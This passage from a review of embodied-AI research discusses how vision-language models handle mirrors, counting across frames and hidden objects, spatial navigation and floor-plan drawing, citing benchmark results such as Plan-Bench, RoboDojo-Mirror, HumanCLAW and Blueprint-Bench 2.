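Plan-Bench has two subtasks on mirrors. Mirror Distinction has 35 open-ended questions about which things in a picture are real and which are reflections. Target Discovery has 40 multiple-choice questions in which the model must use a reflection to work out where an object is and how to get there. Guessing would score 25% on Target Discovery. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

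| Model | Mirror Distinction | Target Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82.9 | 30.0 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 74.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 74.3 | 42.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 71.4 | 50.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 45.7 | 30.0 |

There are so few questions that one answer changes a score by about three points, but the gap between the two columns is still large for most of these models. GPT-5.6-sol usually identifies a reflection correctly but does little better than chance at using one.

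Feng and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3.8-Max recognises an object correctly but fails to connect it to its reflection. In one picture, a paper towel dispenser is visible both directly and in a mirror. The model identifies the two as similar but treats them as separate dispensers, places the target behind the camera, and so chooses the wrong route.

*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests robots' movement policies rather than written plans. Its benchmark, RoboDojo-Mirror, compares the same five systems on eight simulated tasks with and without mirrors, starting from matching positions. Four of the systems output robot movements directly. The fifth, GPT-6 Astra, runs as an agent that examines camera images and calls motion tools. The table shows success rates in per cent.

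| System | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so the team repeated the WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 runs with plain panels of the same size. With two mirrors, WALL-OSS failed 25 runs that it completed with plain panels, and it completed only 2 that it failed with plain panels. For Awomo-0.5 the counts were 42 and 3. In at least half of the failures specific to mirrors, the robot never touched the mirror or the panel, so collisions do not explain those failures.

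However, the panels themselves caused much of the drop in success. The published counts imply that WALL-OSS's success rate fell from 67.5% to about 26% with one plain panel, close to the 21.7% with one mirror. With two plain panels it fell to about 34%, compared with 15.0% with two mirrors. Reflections therefore account for only a small part of the loss with one mirror and a larger part with two.

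The mirrored tabletop adds no obstacle, and on it the robots clearly misjudged where things were. On three grasping tasks, VPP2's success rate fell from 97.8% to 4.4%. In 95.6% of the mirrored runs, its gripper closed and lifted without the target, which never happened on the ordinary table. The tests didn't include an equally unfamiliar but non-reflective surface, so some of the drop may come from the table's strange appearance. On a real robot arm, two other policies also did worse with a mirrored tabletop, with π0.5 falling from 77.5% to 27.5% and FastWAM from 60.0% to 10.0%.

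GPT-6 Astra lost the least, an average of 10.8 points, although it touched the upright mirrors more often than any other system. In a separate test, the robot had to push a T-shaped block away from its own reflection. Astra succeeded in all 15 runs, often changing direction after it hit the mirror. Its advantage may come from correcting its mistakes as much as from seeing better. The systems also had different limits on how long they could run, so the table does not rank them fairly.

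### Whether a correct description removes the error

If grounding errors come from perception, a correct written description of the scene should eliminate them. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested this for absent objects. It gave 12 language models a task and a written list of the objects in a simulated home, and had each model state the robot's goals. The models received no images, so they could not misperceive the scene.

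When the task suited the scene, invented objects made up only 1.5% of the objects that Llama-3.3-70B mentioned and 3.6% of those that Qwen-14B mentioned. The team then replaced the objects on the list with ones from an unrelated scene. For example, a model might be asked to put soap into a washing machine when the list contained only a table and a plate. The shares rose to 37.6% for Llama and 50.6% for Qwen, while Gemini 2.0 Flash reached only 6.0%.

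These results favour the language-prior view for absent objects, since the models followed the instruction and the usual routine over a correct object list. A model may also have assumed that the washing machine was out of sight and so not on the list. The models tested are now old. In a small additional experiment, VLMs given an image as well as the text invented fewer objects.

Perception matters more for errors about which objects are present. In the PRISM experiment, GPT-5.2 succeeded less often when a VLM wrote the object lists. But the VLM only had to name the types of object visible, and Lim and colleagues matched those names to the simulator's object identifiers. The experiment therefore could not show whether the model would pick the wrong one of two mugs.

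*Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (2026) uses the VLM only to report what it sees and a classical planner to compute the steps, as in ViPlan. This worked at least as well as letting the VLM plan, for every model and dataset. With 100 blocks in the scene, though, open-weight models recovered only about 10% of the block positions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 98.9%. Perception can therefore still be the main limit for weaker models in crowded scenes, even when a classical planner does the planning. The models had a complete list of the blocks from the start, so the test provides little evidence about whether models invent objects.

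Only Liu and colleagues tried a written description with mirrors. They hid the blocks and cups from the main camera so that it captured only their reflections, and in some runs they gave the system a detailed description of the scene. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 never completed the task either way. Astra reached the cups in every run but completed the task in only one run out of five with the original instruction and one out of five with the detailed description. These samples are tiny, and the systems had to move objects as well as find them. A similar experiment on written plans, with a description that marks each reflection, would test the perception view more directly.

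A description also cannot fully correct an error about location. "The handle is on the right side of the mug" may help a planner choose a step, but the gripper needs a point in the image or in space. The GPT-5.2 comparison in GroundedPlanBench, where a better pointing model repaired many plans, is the closest thing to a direct test for wrong parts and wrong instances. That result favours the perception view, if perception includes turning what the model sees into coordinates. The napkin example fits the measurement view better, because much of the trouble came from an interface that passed locations through words. State tracking matters little here because most of these tests use a single image, but it becomes important when the model has to recognise the same mug in several frames.

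## Counting: how many there are and which were already counted

A robot that has to load every dirty mug needs to know how many there are, or at least whether any are left. In the mug video, each of the three frames shows two mugs, but the kitchen contains only four.

To reach four, a model has to solve up to three problems. It has to count the mugs in each frame without including the reflection of A. It has to recognise that B and C appear twice and count each only once. And if a cereal box hides part of the counter, it has to allow for mugs behind the box. A model may solve one of these problems and fail at another, so researchers test them separately.

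### Two, four or six mugs

Let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the sets of mugs in the three frames. The correct total is the size of their union, which counts each mug once. The counts for the individual frames only set limits on it:

max |Fᵢ| ≤ |F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ F₃| ≤ |F₁| + |F₂| + |F₃|.

With two mugs in every frame, the total could be anything from two, if all the frames show the same pair, to six, if no mug appears twice. Counting each frame perfectly cannot narrow this range. The model has to keep track of which mug is which, then subtract the two repeats from six to get four.

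A plan for n mugs has 2n + 3 steps: two for each mug, plus opening, shutting and starting the dishwasher. A wrong total therefore changes the length of the plan:

| How the model counts | Mugs | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the largest single frame | 2 | 7 | Every step works, but two mugs stay on the counter |
| Matches mugs across frames | 4 | 11 | The plan succeeds |
| Adds the frames together | 6 | 15 | Step 10 fails because no mug is left to pick up |

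The undercount leaves out the steps for two mugs, so the robot stops too early. With the overcount, all four mugs are in the rack by step 9, but the robot gets stuck at step 10 and never starts the machine. It might also take a mug out of the rack and load it again.

A closed-loop planner can avoid some of this by taking a new picture after each mug and continuing until the counter is empty. This works as long as the whole counter fits in the picture. If the robot has to turn to see the far end, it again needs a record of what it has seen and done. The benchmarks below score only the number a model gives, so they measure how often models miscount but not how often a miscount ruins a plan.

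### Familiar things with an unusual number of parts

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found that VLMs struggle to count even a handful of objects in one picture when the objects are familiar and the number is unusual. They added a third leg to pictures of 23 birds and a fifth leg to pictures of 68 mammals, and made similar changes to logos, flags, chess positions and game boards. They then asked five VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

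On unaltered pictures, the models answered every question correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the one the team had predicted from habit, such as four legs for a mammal. Accuracy on animal legs was 2.1%. One of the seven tasks raises the overall average because it consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models did about as well as guessing. The other six tasks average 11.4%.

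The image backgrounds seem to trigger the habitual answers. When the team removed them, accuracy rose to 38.1% and the share of habitual answers fell to 35.1%. Telling the models to answer only from what is visible raised accuracy by less than two points. GPT-5, released later, scored 30.7% overall, with 84.7% on chess pieces and 4.8% on animal legs.

Moondream-2B, a small model whose training included counting and pointing, got 74.4% of the leg questions right. Pointing at each leg may help because it ties the count to places in the picture. The skill did not carry over to every kind of picture, since the model scored zero on a task with grids of dots and tally marks.

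Newer models do better but still have the problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture is normal and the other has the wrong number of some feature, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen VLMs answered four-option multiple-choice questions about the pictures. They averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 64.6% on the altered ones.

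In about 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. If they were just poor at counting, their wrong answers would be more spread out. The models also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the picture had fewer parts than normal and 22% to 36% of the time when it had more.

These scores come from models with reasoning switched off. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched it on for four models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of only 3.8 points.

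Many kitchen fixtures have a usual number of parts. A robot told to turn off every burner might plan four steps for a hob with five burners and leave one on. Loose objects such as mugs have no usual number, so the habit of assuming one should do less harm in the mug task.

### Whether the right count is inside the model

A wrong answer could mean that the model never encoded the extra leg, or that it encoded the leg and answered "four" anyway. Researchers can distinguish the two cases with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). If the probe can recover the right count, the activations contained that information.

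Vo and colleagues probed a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, to see whether its activations distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals. For comparison, they did the same with pictures of four or five plain rectangles. The table shows the percentage of correct classifications at each stage and of correct answers from the model itself. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the count | Animal legs | Rectangles |
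|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Probe on the visual tokens | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answer | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a probe could usually tell them apart from four-legged ones even at the last layer. The team concludes that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. The rectangle results complicate that conclusion, because pictures have no usual number of rectangles, yet the model still answered a third of those questions wrongly while the probe made no mistakes. Part of the failure must therefore come from turning the information into an answer, even when no prior expectation interferes. The animal result may also be flawed, because the five-legged pictures went through an extra round of editing and the probe may have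 picked up traces of it.

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in objects without a usual number. They showed four VLMs simple pictures of one to nine coloured shapes. They trained two sets of probes on the models' activations, one to predict the true count and the other to predict the model's answer.

All but the simplest type of probe recovered the true count with an average F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, above 80%. The models' accuracy on these pictures averages 54% across the published results, so the probes must often have recovered the right count when the model answered wrongly. The probes could also read the true count from earlier layers than they could read the model's answer. For two of the four probe types, the directions in the activations that encoded the true count were almost perpendicular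 to those that encoded the answer.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the team also tested whether changing the activations would change the answer. Let x be the activations at one layer, y the true count and ŷ the model's answer, and let w_c be the probe's weights for a count of c. The team pushed the activations from the wrong count towards the right one:

x̃ = x + α · RMS(x) · (w_y − w_ŷ) / ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖.

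Here α sets the strength of the push, and RMS(x), the typical size of the activations, scales the push to match them. The experiment tested only InternVL2-1B, whose accuracy on shapes of varied colours rose from about 27% to 46%. Pushing in a random direction did not help, so the probe had found a direction that affects the answer. But the method needs the right answer in advance, and a successful push does not prove that the model had counted correctly beforehand.

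A model might also fail because it gives too little attention to the parts it has to count. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the altered part of a picture was 35.2% higher when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. When they artificially increased attention to those parts in 14 models, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points on average, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. Weak attention therefore explains only a small part of the 42-point accuracy gap between normal and altered pictures, at least as far as this method can correct it.

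*Counting Circuits* (2026) identifies four kinds of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that matter for counting. Some locate the objects, some carry visual information to the text, some add up the count, and some register whether an object exists or how hard the picture is. The models it covers struggle to count even fewer than ten black dots. A model could locate every dot and still get the total wrong because a later stage failed.

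The right count can thus often be read from inside the model even when its answer is wrong, at least in models with up to 8 billion parameters and pictures with up to nine objects. This is evidence against the simplest version of the perception view, in which the visual evidence never gets past the encoder. For altered animals, it favours the language-prior view. Plain shapes have no usual number for the model to fall back on, so the more likely fault is a poor connection between the model's internal count and its output. Crowded scenes may differ because interference between similar objects, which Campbell and colleagues attribute to the binding problem, could corrupt the count at an earlier stage.

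### The same object in several frames

Plan-Bench directly tests whether a model can keep track of which objects it has already counted. Its Persistent Counting subtask has 50 open-ended questions about image sequences from a household simulator, in which the objects to be counted may appear in more than one image.

Feng and colleagues report that every model they tested gets more than half of these questions wrong. Kimi-K3 does best, with 48% right. Qwen3.8-Max, the best model on the whole benchmark, gets 38%, its lowest score on any of the 16 subtasks. Claude-Opus-4.8 and Gemini-3.1-Pro score 34%, and GPT-5.6-sol scores 30%. Each question is worth two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

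The same models can plan well when a quantity is limited. Kimi-K3 and Gemini-3.1-Pro both score 93.3% on Capacity Planning, a set of 30 multiple-choice questions about plans that respect limits such as how much a container can hold. The formats differ, and guessing would score 25% on Capacity Planning but almost nothing on Persistent Counting. Still, the gap between the models' scores on the two tests is large enough to suggest that getting the right number from several images is harder for them than planning with a number.

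In one failure the team illustrates, Qwen3.8-Max treats two different objects as the same one because their surroundings look alike. This is the opposite of the error that produces six mugs. Suppose mug B stands beside a kettle and mug D beside a similar coffee pot. A model that relies on the surroundings may take B and D for the same mug and count three. Telling a model to watch for repeats could make this error more common. The team does not report how many wrong answers were too high and how many were too low.

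Low scores on these questions fit the state-tracking view but don't prove it. Plan-Bench doesn't also test whether the models can count the objects in each image separately, so some of the wrong totals may come from missing objects in a single image rather than from failing to match objects across images.

### Counting through a long video

A robot that works all day sees far more than a few frames. To test counting over long videos, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cambrian-S*, joined video tours of different rooms into recordings of 10 to 120 minutes. The model has to give the total number of, say, chairs across all the rooms. A near miss gets partial credit, and an answer off by more than half gets none.

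Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 10.9 out of 100 on the one-hour videos, and the two-hour videos exceeded its input limit. It also gave similar small numbers whether the video contained a few of the objects or many. The team attributes this to the model relying on numbers in its training data, which would be another kind of prior, this time about how large the answer to a counting question usually is.

Training on more videos of rooms did not solve the problem. The team's own model, Cambrian-S-7B, scored 73.2 on counting in the short, single-room videos of VSI-Bench, where always giving the most frequent answer would score 62.1. On ten-minute videos of several rooms, sampled at one frame per second, it scored 0.6.

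The team then added a small network that predicts the features of the next frame. A large prediction error suggests that the camera has entered a new room. The system then records a count for the room it has just left, clears its stored frames and starts again, adding up the counts at the end. When the team asked for a running total at ten points in each video, this method scored 38% on ten-minute videos and about 28% on two-hour ones. Gemini Live and GPT-Realtime, two commercial models for live video, scored below 15% on the ten-minute videos and close to zero on the longest.

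Adding up the counts from each room gives the right total only if the camera never returns to a room. Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, tested this by playing each ten-minute video several times in a row. Repeating a video adds no new chairs, so the correct answer stays the same, but the system's score fell from 42% to 0% after five repeats.

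This result is the clearest evidence on whether a system keeps track of what it has already counted. The method handled long videos by counting repeats as new, the same mistake as the model that adds two, two and two to get six mugs. The original test could not reveal this because none of its rooms appears twice. The mistake would matter a great deal for a household robot, which returns to the same kitchen all day. The result also supports the measurement view in one respect, because a higher score on the original test did not mean that the system had learned to recognise repeats. These results cover only models from 2025.

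### Objects that are partly hidden

Even a perfect record of the visible objects gives the wrong total if others are hidden. *CAPTURe* (2025) tests whether models can infer the number of hidden objects when the objects form a pattern. For example, if glasses stand on a shelf in three rows of four and a box hides two of them, a model should use the pattern to count twelve glasses, although only ten are visible.

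*CAPTURe* tested GPT-4o, InternVL2, Molmo and Qwen2-VL. All four struggled to count the objects, both when part of the pattern was covered and when everything was in view. Giving them the locations of the hidden objects improved their counts. *CAPTURe* therefore attributes the errors to difficulty both in reasoning about what is hidden and in counting itself. These models are two generations or more behind the current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of how a planner would do today. Distinguishing the two problems is more useful, because a robot can often remove the first by moving the box or looking from another side.

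A model can also miscount by continuing a pattern that doesn't hold. In one task, Vo and colleagues showed five models a grid in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted that cell's contents correctly only 22.4% of the time, even though it was in full view, and more than half of their wrong answers matched the pattern. A model that relies on a pattern to count twelve glasses behind a box would also count twelve on an open shelf with one glass missing. A planner should extend a pattern only where something blocks the view, so it needs to distinguish a spot it can't see from one it can see is empty.

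Hidden objects are harder to count in most kitchens than on a shelf of glasses in rows. If a cereal box hides part of the counter in the mug video, a model can't tell from the arrangement of the four visible mugs whether a fifth is behind the box. The correct count is then "at least four", and a plan that assumes exactly four may start the dishwasher with a dirty mug still on the counter.

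## Spatial navigation: where things are and where the body is

A planner that has counted the mugs correctly still has to get the robot to each one and back to the dishwasher. What is "left" or "ahead" changes as the robot moves, so the planner needs to know the kitchen's layout, the robot's position and the direction it faces.

Early work attributed poor navigation to trouble with layout, because VLMs seemed unable to combine what they saw into one map. More recent experiments suggest that the best models have become much better at this, but that models still fail to keep track of where the body is.

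### From the camera's view to a map and back

The egocentric view describes the scene from the robot's camera. The map view, which psychologists call allocentric, gives positions that stay the same wherever the robot stands. Suppose the kitchen floor has a grid, with x in metres to the east and y in metres to the north. The robot starts at (0, 0), facing north, and sees the dishwasher 2 m ahead and 1 m to the right. Ahead is north and right is east, so the dishwasher is at (1, 2).

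The robot then goes to (0, 3) and turns to face south. The dishwasher is now 1 m east and 1 m south of it. A robot facing south has east on its left, so the dishwasher is 1 m ahead and 1 m to the left. "Turn right" was correct at the start but is now wrong, although only the robot has moved.

In general, let p be the robot's position and θ its heading, measured clockwise from north. The direction straight ahead is f = (sin θ, cos θ), and the direction to the right is r = (cos θ, −sin θ). An object that appears a metres ahead and b metres to the right has the map position

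q = p + a f + b r.

To get from the map back to the robot's view, the planner computes

a = (q − p) · f and b = (q − p) · r.

At the second position, q − p = (1, −1), f = (0, −1) and r = (−1, 0). This gives a = 1 and b = −1, where the minus sign means left.

An error in the robot's position p shifts every object on the map by the same amount. An error in its heading θ rotates the objects around the robot, so distant ones move the most. When the robot is at its starting point, a heading error of 5° displaces the dishwasher by about 20 cm.

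Many robots estimate p and θ from their wheels or joints. A VLM that receives only images has to infer them from how the images change, and these changes can be misleading. For example, when the camera turns right, everything in view slides left.

### Evidence for a missing map

VSI-Bench, the 2024 test by Yang and colleagues, has over 5,000 questions about 288 video tours of real interiors. The videos come from collections of 3D scans, which supply the true position of every object. The eight tasks include judging directions and distances, estimating the size of a room and planning a route. Each numerical answer is scored by the share of ten error limits it meets, ranging from 50% down to 5%.

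People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points above the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored 94% to 100% on questions about layout and order of appearance. Their lead was much smaller on questions about exact sizes and distances, which people also have to guess.

To find the cause, the team asked Gemini to explain its answers, then analysed 163 of the wrong ones by hand. They attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning, meaning mistakes about distance, direction or size, or in converting between the camera's view and the map. Misrecognised objects and faulty logic or language accounted for the rest. This is weak evidence about the model's internal workings, because its explanations may not match how it reached its answers.

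A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed the information available to the model. The team asked Gemini to place the objects from a video on a 10 × 10 grid. For neighbouring objects, the distance on the grid was right to within one square 64% of the time, but accuracy fell steeply for objects farther apart. The team concluded from this result that models form only local maps.

Gemini then answered questions about which object is closest to another, with or without a map:

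| Map available to the model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Its own, 10 × 10 | 56 |
| Its own, 20 × 20 | 54 |
| Correct map, 10 × 10 | 66 |
| Correct map, 20 × 20 | 78 |

Drawing a map first added ten points to Gemini's score, so the model had information about the layout that it did not use when it answered directly. Asking it to reason step by step in words instead lowered its average over the whole benchmark by about 4%. The correct maps helped more than the model's own, so errors in its maps caused some of its wrong answers. Even with the best map, 22% of the answers were wrong, so Gemini also had trouble reading a map. The distance between two objects is the same from every viewpoint, so this experiment could not show whether the model knew its own position or heading.

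Scores on VSI-Bench have risen since then. *ChainSpace* (2026) lists 52.5 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 57.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Models with extra training on spatial questions do better. The best SenseNova-SI model reaches 68.8, according to *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), and *SpatialDuet* (2026) gives 67.5 for Cambrian-S-7B. *SpatialSpeak* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set a new best result by first training a model to output the 3D positions of objects. Some of the rise may come from models using shortcuts in the questions rather than forming better maps.

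*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, gives a reason to suspect this. A model is given photographs of a room and a description of a change, such as moving one object or rotating the whole layout, and must say how things would then be arranged without seeing the result. About a third of the 3,862 questions leave the room unchanged, as a baseline. People scored 87.2%, the best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, and guessing would give 25.9%.

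Six models with special spatial training, including Cambrian-S-7B and a SenseNova-SI model, scored only 25.7% to 29.1%. Their training evidently did not give them a map they could use for unfamiliar questions. General-purpose models of similar size did better, so the training may have made the six models worse at new kinds of question.

Leiphone's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the benchmark, reports that scores rose by an average of 30.7 points for proprietary models and 10.9 for open-weight ones when the team supplied the objects' positions, sizes and orientations as text. Much of the proprietary models' difficulty therefore lies in extracting the layout from the photographs. The open-weight models gained less from a correct layout, so they probably have more trouble using one, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

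### Following the body's turns

A robot with a good map still has to work out where it is on the map and what lies to its left. SpaceCast-Bench tests a similar skill by asking for directions relative to the camera, relative to the room, and from the standpoint of an object in the room. Answering from an object's standpoint requires the same calculation as working out the robot's view from (0, 3), because the model has to reason from a position and heading other than the camera's.

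All four general-purpose models in the published comparison did worst on directions from an object's standpoint. Qwen3.7-Plus got 58.4% of the room-based directions right, 53.9% of the camera-based ones and 48.3% of the object-based ones. Qwen3.5-27B got 38.7%, 38.5% and 24.0%, the last of which is about what guessing would give. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) found a similar weakness with different tasks, among which perspective-taking had the widest gap between people and the best model, at 51 percentage points.

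Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, help locate the fault by testing navigation with and without images. In one task, the model gets a complete map drawn in text characters and has to mark a route that avoids the obstacles. GPT-5 succeeded in all 300 runs, 100 on each of three maps. In another task, a character starts facing north and follows written instructions such as "turn left" or "make a U-turn". GPT-5 gave the correct final heading in 98%, 82% and 100% of runs at the three levels of difficulty.

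The team then tested the models with images, taking five frames from each of 100 short walks and asking which way the camera had turned. GPT-5 answered correctly 64% of the time, and the 11 other VLMs scored between 37% and 53%. The models tended to answer "right" whichever way the camera had turned. Han and colleagues suggest that the models favour the word because it also means "correct", but did not test this explanation.

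GPT-5 could therefore plan on a map and update a heading when the turn was described in words, but it often failed to identify the turn from images. This suggests that the model can do some spatial reasoning, and it supports the perception and state-tracking views more than the language-prior view. However, three text maps are a narrow test, and the study gives no human score for the five-frame task, so some turns may be hard for anyone to judge.

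Results from November 2026 suggest that this kind of problem persists in models newer than GPT-5. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) includes 500 spatial questions about 20 scenes. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 92.8% of the questions about relative position, 72.3% of those about rotation, 50.0% of those about translation (movement from one place to another) and 27.4% of those about distance. No model exceeded 55% on translation or 34% on distance. A planner with similar scores may correctly place the dishwasher to the right of the sink and still misjudge how far the robot has to go.

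### When extra views mislead

A moving robot collects many frames, most of them taken from positions it has since left. When the robot is at (0, 3), for example, the frame from its starting point still shows the dishwasher on the right. A planner has to decide which frames are relevant to the question and how they relate to each other.

Feng and colleagues tested this with the Spatial Relations questions in Plan-Bench. They gave seven models one informative view, either alone or with two or four other views that contained misleading cues. All seven did well with the informative view alone and got worse as the team added misleading ones. With four added, Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from 90.9% to 68.2%, and Qwen3.5-2B's from 93.2% to 22.7%.

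The subtask has 44 questions, so these percentages mean that the larger model fell from 40 correct answers to 30, and the smaller one from 41 to 10. The models did almost equally well with one view, and the smaller one fell behind only when they had to choose among views or combine them, as the state-tracking explanation would predict. The models may also have done worse simply because they had more to look at. A control with four irrelevant but harmless views would separate the two effects.

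Model size doesn't fully explain the losses, since Gemma-4-31B lost more than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Extra images can help if they connect what the model has already seen. In SpaceCast-Bench, many questions involve objects that never appear together in one photograph, and models combined the photographs better when the set included intermediate views. More footage of a kitchen will therefore help a planner mainly when the model can tell how the views fit together.

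### HumanCLAW: finding, reaching and sitting

In the tests so far, the model only answers questions. HumanCLAW, which Li and colleagues at Meta and four universities published in August 2026, has the model control a simulated human body. In each of the benchmark's 1,218 episodes, set in 41 houses, the model has to find an object of a given type and bring the body right up to it. In 597 episodes the target is a bed, couch or toilet, and the body also has to sit on it. The rest, with chairs, potted plants and televisions as targets, end when the body reaches the object.

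Every half second of simulated time, the VLM receives the current camera image and a short written record of recent steps. It chooses one of eight commands, such as walk, turn, sit or stop, and sets a value such as the angle of the turn. A separate controller moves the body. In tests, the body covered 97% of the commanded distance when walking and 99% of the commanded angle when turning. Walls block the body and it can knock things over, but it cannot lose its balance. Most failures should therefore come from the VLM's choice of command rather than from clumsy movement.

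The scoring combines what happens in the simulator with what the model reports or does:

- Found: the target fills at least 100 pixels of the 512 × 512 image, and the model reports seeing it.
- Reached: the body is within 20 cm of the box that encloses the target, and the model chooses to stop.
- Sat: the hips touch the target after a sit command, and the body is still there when the model stops.

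The table shows all nine models' results as percentages. Scores in the third column don't depend on whether the model stopped. The last column covers only the 597 sitting episodes.

| Model | Found | Came within 20 cm | Reached | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 64.9 | 44.7 | 42.4 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 58.5 | 23.6 | 21.6 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.1 | 35.6 | 28.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 3.4 |
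| Qwen3.6-27B | 51.0 | 34.8 | 20.9 | 0.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 46.8 | 12.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.6 | 14.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.8 | 17.7 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude-4.8 | 32.6 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 1.5 |

GPT-5.5 got close enough to the target in 27.7% of episodes but stopped there in only half of those. Gemini-3.1's success rate at reaching the target would rise from 42.4% to 52.5% if the distance limit were 1 m instead of 20 cm, so it often stopped a little too soon.

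Li and colleagues assigned causes automatically. A program replayed each failed episode and went through a fixed list of rules, and the first rule that matched became the only cause. Over the nine models together, 3,706 of the 5,473 episodes in which the model found the target ended without reaching it:

| What happened | Share of failures to reach (%) |
|---|---|
| Stopped more than 20 cm away | 30 |
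| Arrived but kept moving | 20 |
| Turned away and lost the target | 16 |
| Stuck against an obstacle but kept trying to walk | 14 |
| Moved freely but never closed in | 10 |
| Reported a target that had left the view | 9 |

Almost two thirds of these failures involve stopping too far away, failing to stop on arrival or walking against an obstacle. The team regards all three as failures to know where the body is.

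Sitting went wrong in a similar way. In 513 of the 726 episodes where the body reached a seat, it did not end up sitting on it. In 58% of these failures it sat on empty air, and in 14% it sat on the wrong object or the floor. In another 9% it sat on the target and then moved off. In the remaining 19%, the model never gave a sit command.

The team argues that sight is not the main problem by comparing how often the target was in view with how often the model reported it. The target came into view in 69.9% of Gemini-3.1's episodes and the model reported it in 64.9%, so it rarely overlooked a visible target. The argument holds less well for weaker models such as Claude-4.8, where the target came into view in 55.7% of episodes but the model reported it in only 32.6%.

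About half of all episodes failed before the model had found anything. In 23% of these failures, the target was in view but the model never reported it. The team attributes another 38% to incoherent search, but that figure may include sensible searches that ran out of time. The program used this label for every episode in which the target never came into view and no other rule applied, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, or 50 seconds of movement.

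The diagnosis of poor body awareness is also questionable, because the rules infer awareness from behaviour. If the body moves less than 10 cm per step for eight steps while the model keeps commanding it to walk, the program records that the model was unaware of being stuck. A model that noticed the obstacle and tried to push past it would be recorded the same way. When a model stops too early, the team counts this as a failure to locate the body, but it could equally be a failure of perception, in which the model sees a couch clearly but misjudges how far away it is. VLMs also do badly on questions about distance when they have no body to control, which makes this explanation more plausible.

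The failures most plausibly about the body are those in which it walks against an obstacle or sits on air. Its legs or feet were colliding with something on 28% to 45% of steps, depending on the model. The lack of signals from touch and the joints matters most here, because a person would feel the contact. Giving the model ten images instead of one made the results worse, so adding past images is not an easy substitute for those signals. The experiment therefore shows only that a VLM loses track of the body when it steers by camera alone.

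### Floor plans as good as people's

If VLMs can't form a global map, they should also fail at drawing one. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, tests this. An AI agent looks through about 20 interior photographs of an apartment and draws a floor plan showing the rooms and the doorways between them. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes from one to the next. A random plan scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1.

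The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 0.586, the same as people. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra 0.497. GPT-5.5, one of the leaders when the benchmark came out, scores 0.362. People drew only 12 of the apartments, so their score is less certain.

The result is strong evidence against the general claim that VLMs cannot build maps. To connect the rooms correctly, a model has to recognise the same doorway in different photographs and fit the views into one layout. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro could do this only for neighbouring objects. Yang and colleagues' diagnosis was reasonable for the models of that time, but it no longer holds for the best ones, at least when they have ample time to study the photographs.

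The score leaves out much of what a robot needs, though. Half of it depends on which rooms are connected, and most of the rest depends on the numbers of rooms and doors. Andon Labs ignores rotation and mirror reversal when it compares a plan with the real one, so a plan with left and right swapped throughout can still get full marks. A mirrored map of the kitchen would put the dishwasher at (−1, 2) instead of (1, 2), and the robot would turn the wrong way. The plan also doesn't have to show where the photographer stood. The best models use their notes to record what apartments usually look like, so some of the score may come from knowing typical layouts rather than from the photographs.

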